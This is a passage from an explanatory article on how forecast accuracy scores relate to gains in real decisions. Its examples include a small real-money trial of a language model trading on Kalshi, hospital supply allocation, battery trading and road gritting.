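They also ran a trial with real money, in which the model Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It turned $200 into $361 after paying $26 in fees, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return would have been 24%. The trial shows that the rule can make a profit on a small scale at real prices and after fees, but 129 markets in less than a month are too few to establish a lasting advantage. Kagan works for Kalshi, which earns fees from such trades.

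### Which features of a decision matter

The cases differ in how much of the forecast the user needs:

| Decision | What the user takes from the forecast | Did better scores bring larger gains? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading with a battery | The order of the hours and two price limits | Usually for large gaps, about half the time for small ones |
| Dividing hospital supplies | Each state's need relative to the others | Mostly over 13 weeks, only weakly at the peak |
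| Betting on the 2024 election | The side of the price | Almost always, but with few independent outcomes |
| Language models, equal bets | The side of the price | Hardly in 2025, fairly well in 2026 |
| Language models, larger bets on larger disagreements | The side of the price and the distance from it | Well |

Scores seem to track gains more closely when the decision uses more of the forecast. The proportional betting rule uses the same distances as the Brier score, and its returns followed the scores most closely. A user with one threshold or a few percentiles ignores most of what a general score measures, so a small lead in score can easily come from parts of the forecast that don't affect the decision. A large lead, like that of the flexible electricity forecasts, is a safer guide to gains, probably because a much better forecast tends to be better in most parts.

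Whether the action can change also matters. In early December and late February, hospital admissions were so far below 15,000 that almost any division of the supplies would have met the need. Avoidable unmet need averaged less than 100 units across the models, however much their forecasts differed.

The effect of a constraint depends on which forecast errors it makes harmless. Suppose the road manager had enough lorries for only half the county's roads on a frosty night. If every road mattered equally, she would need to know only which roads were most likely to freeze. A service that overstated the risk everywhere but ranked the roads correctly would serve her as well as a perfectly calibrated one, although its Brier score would be worse.
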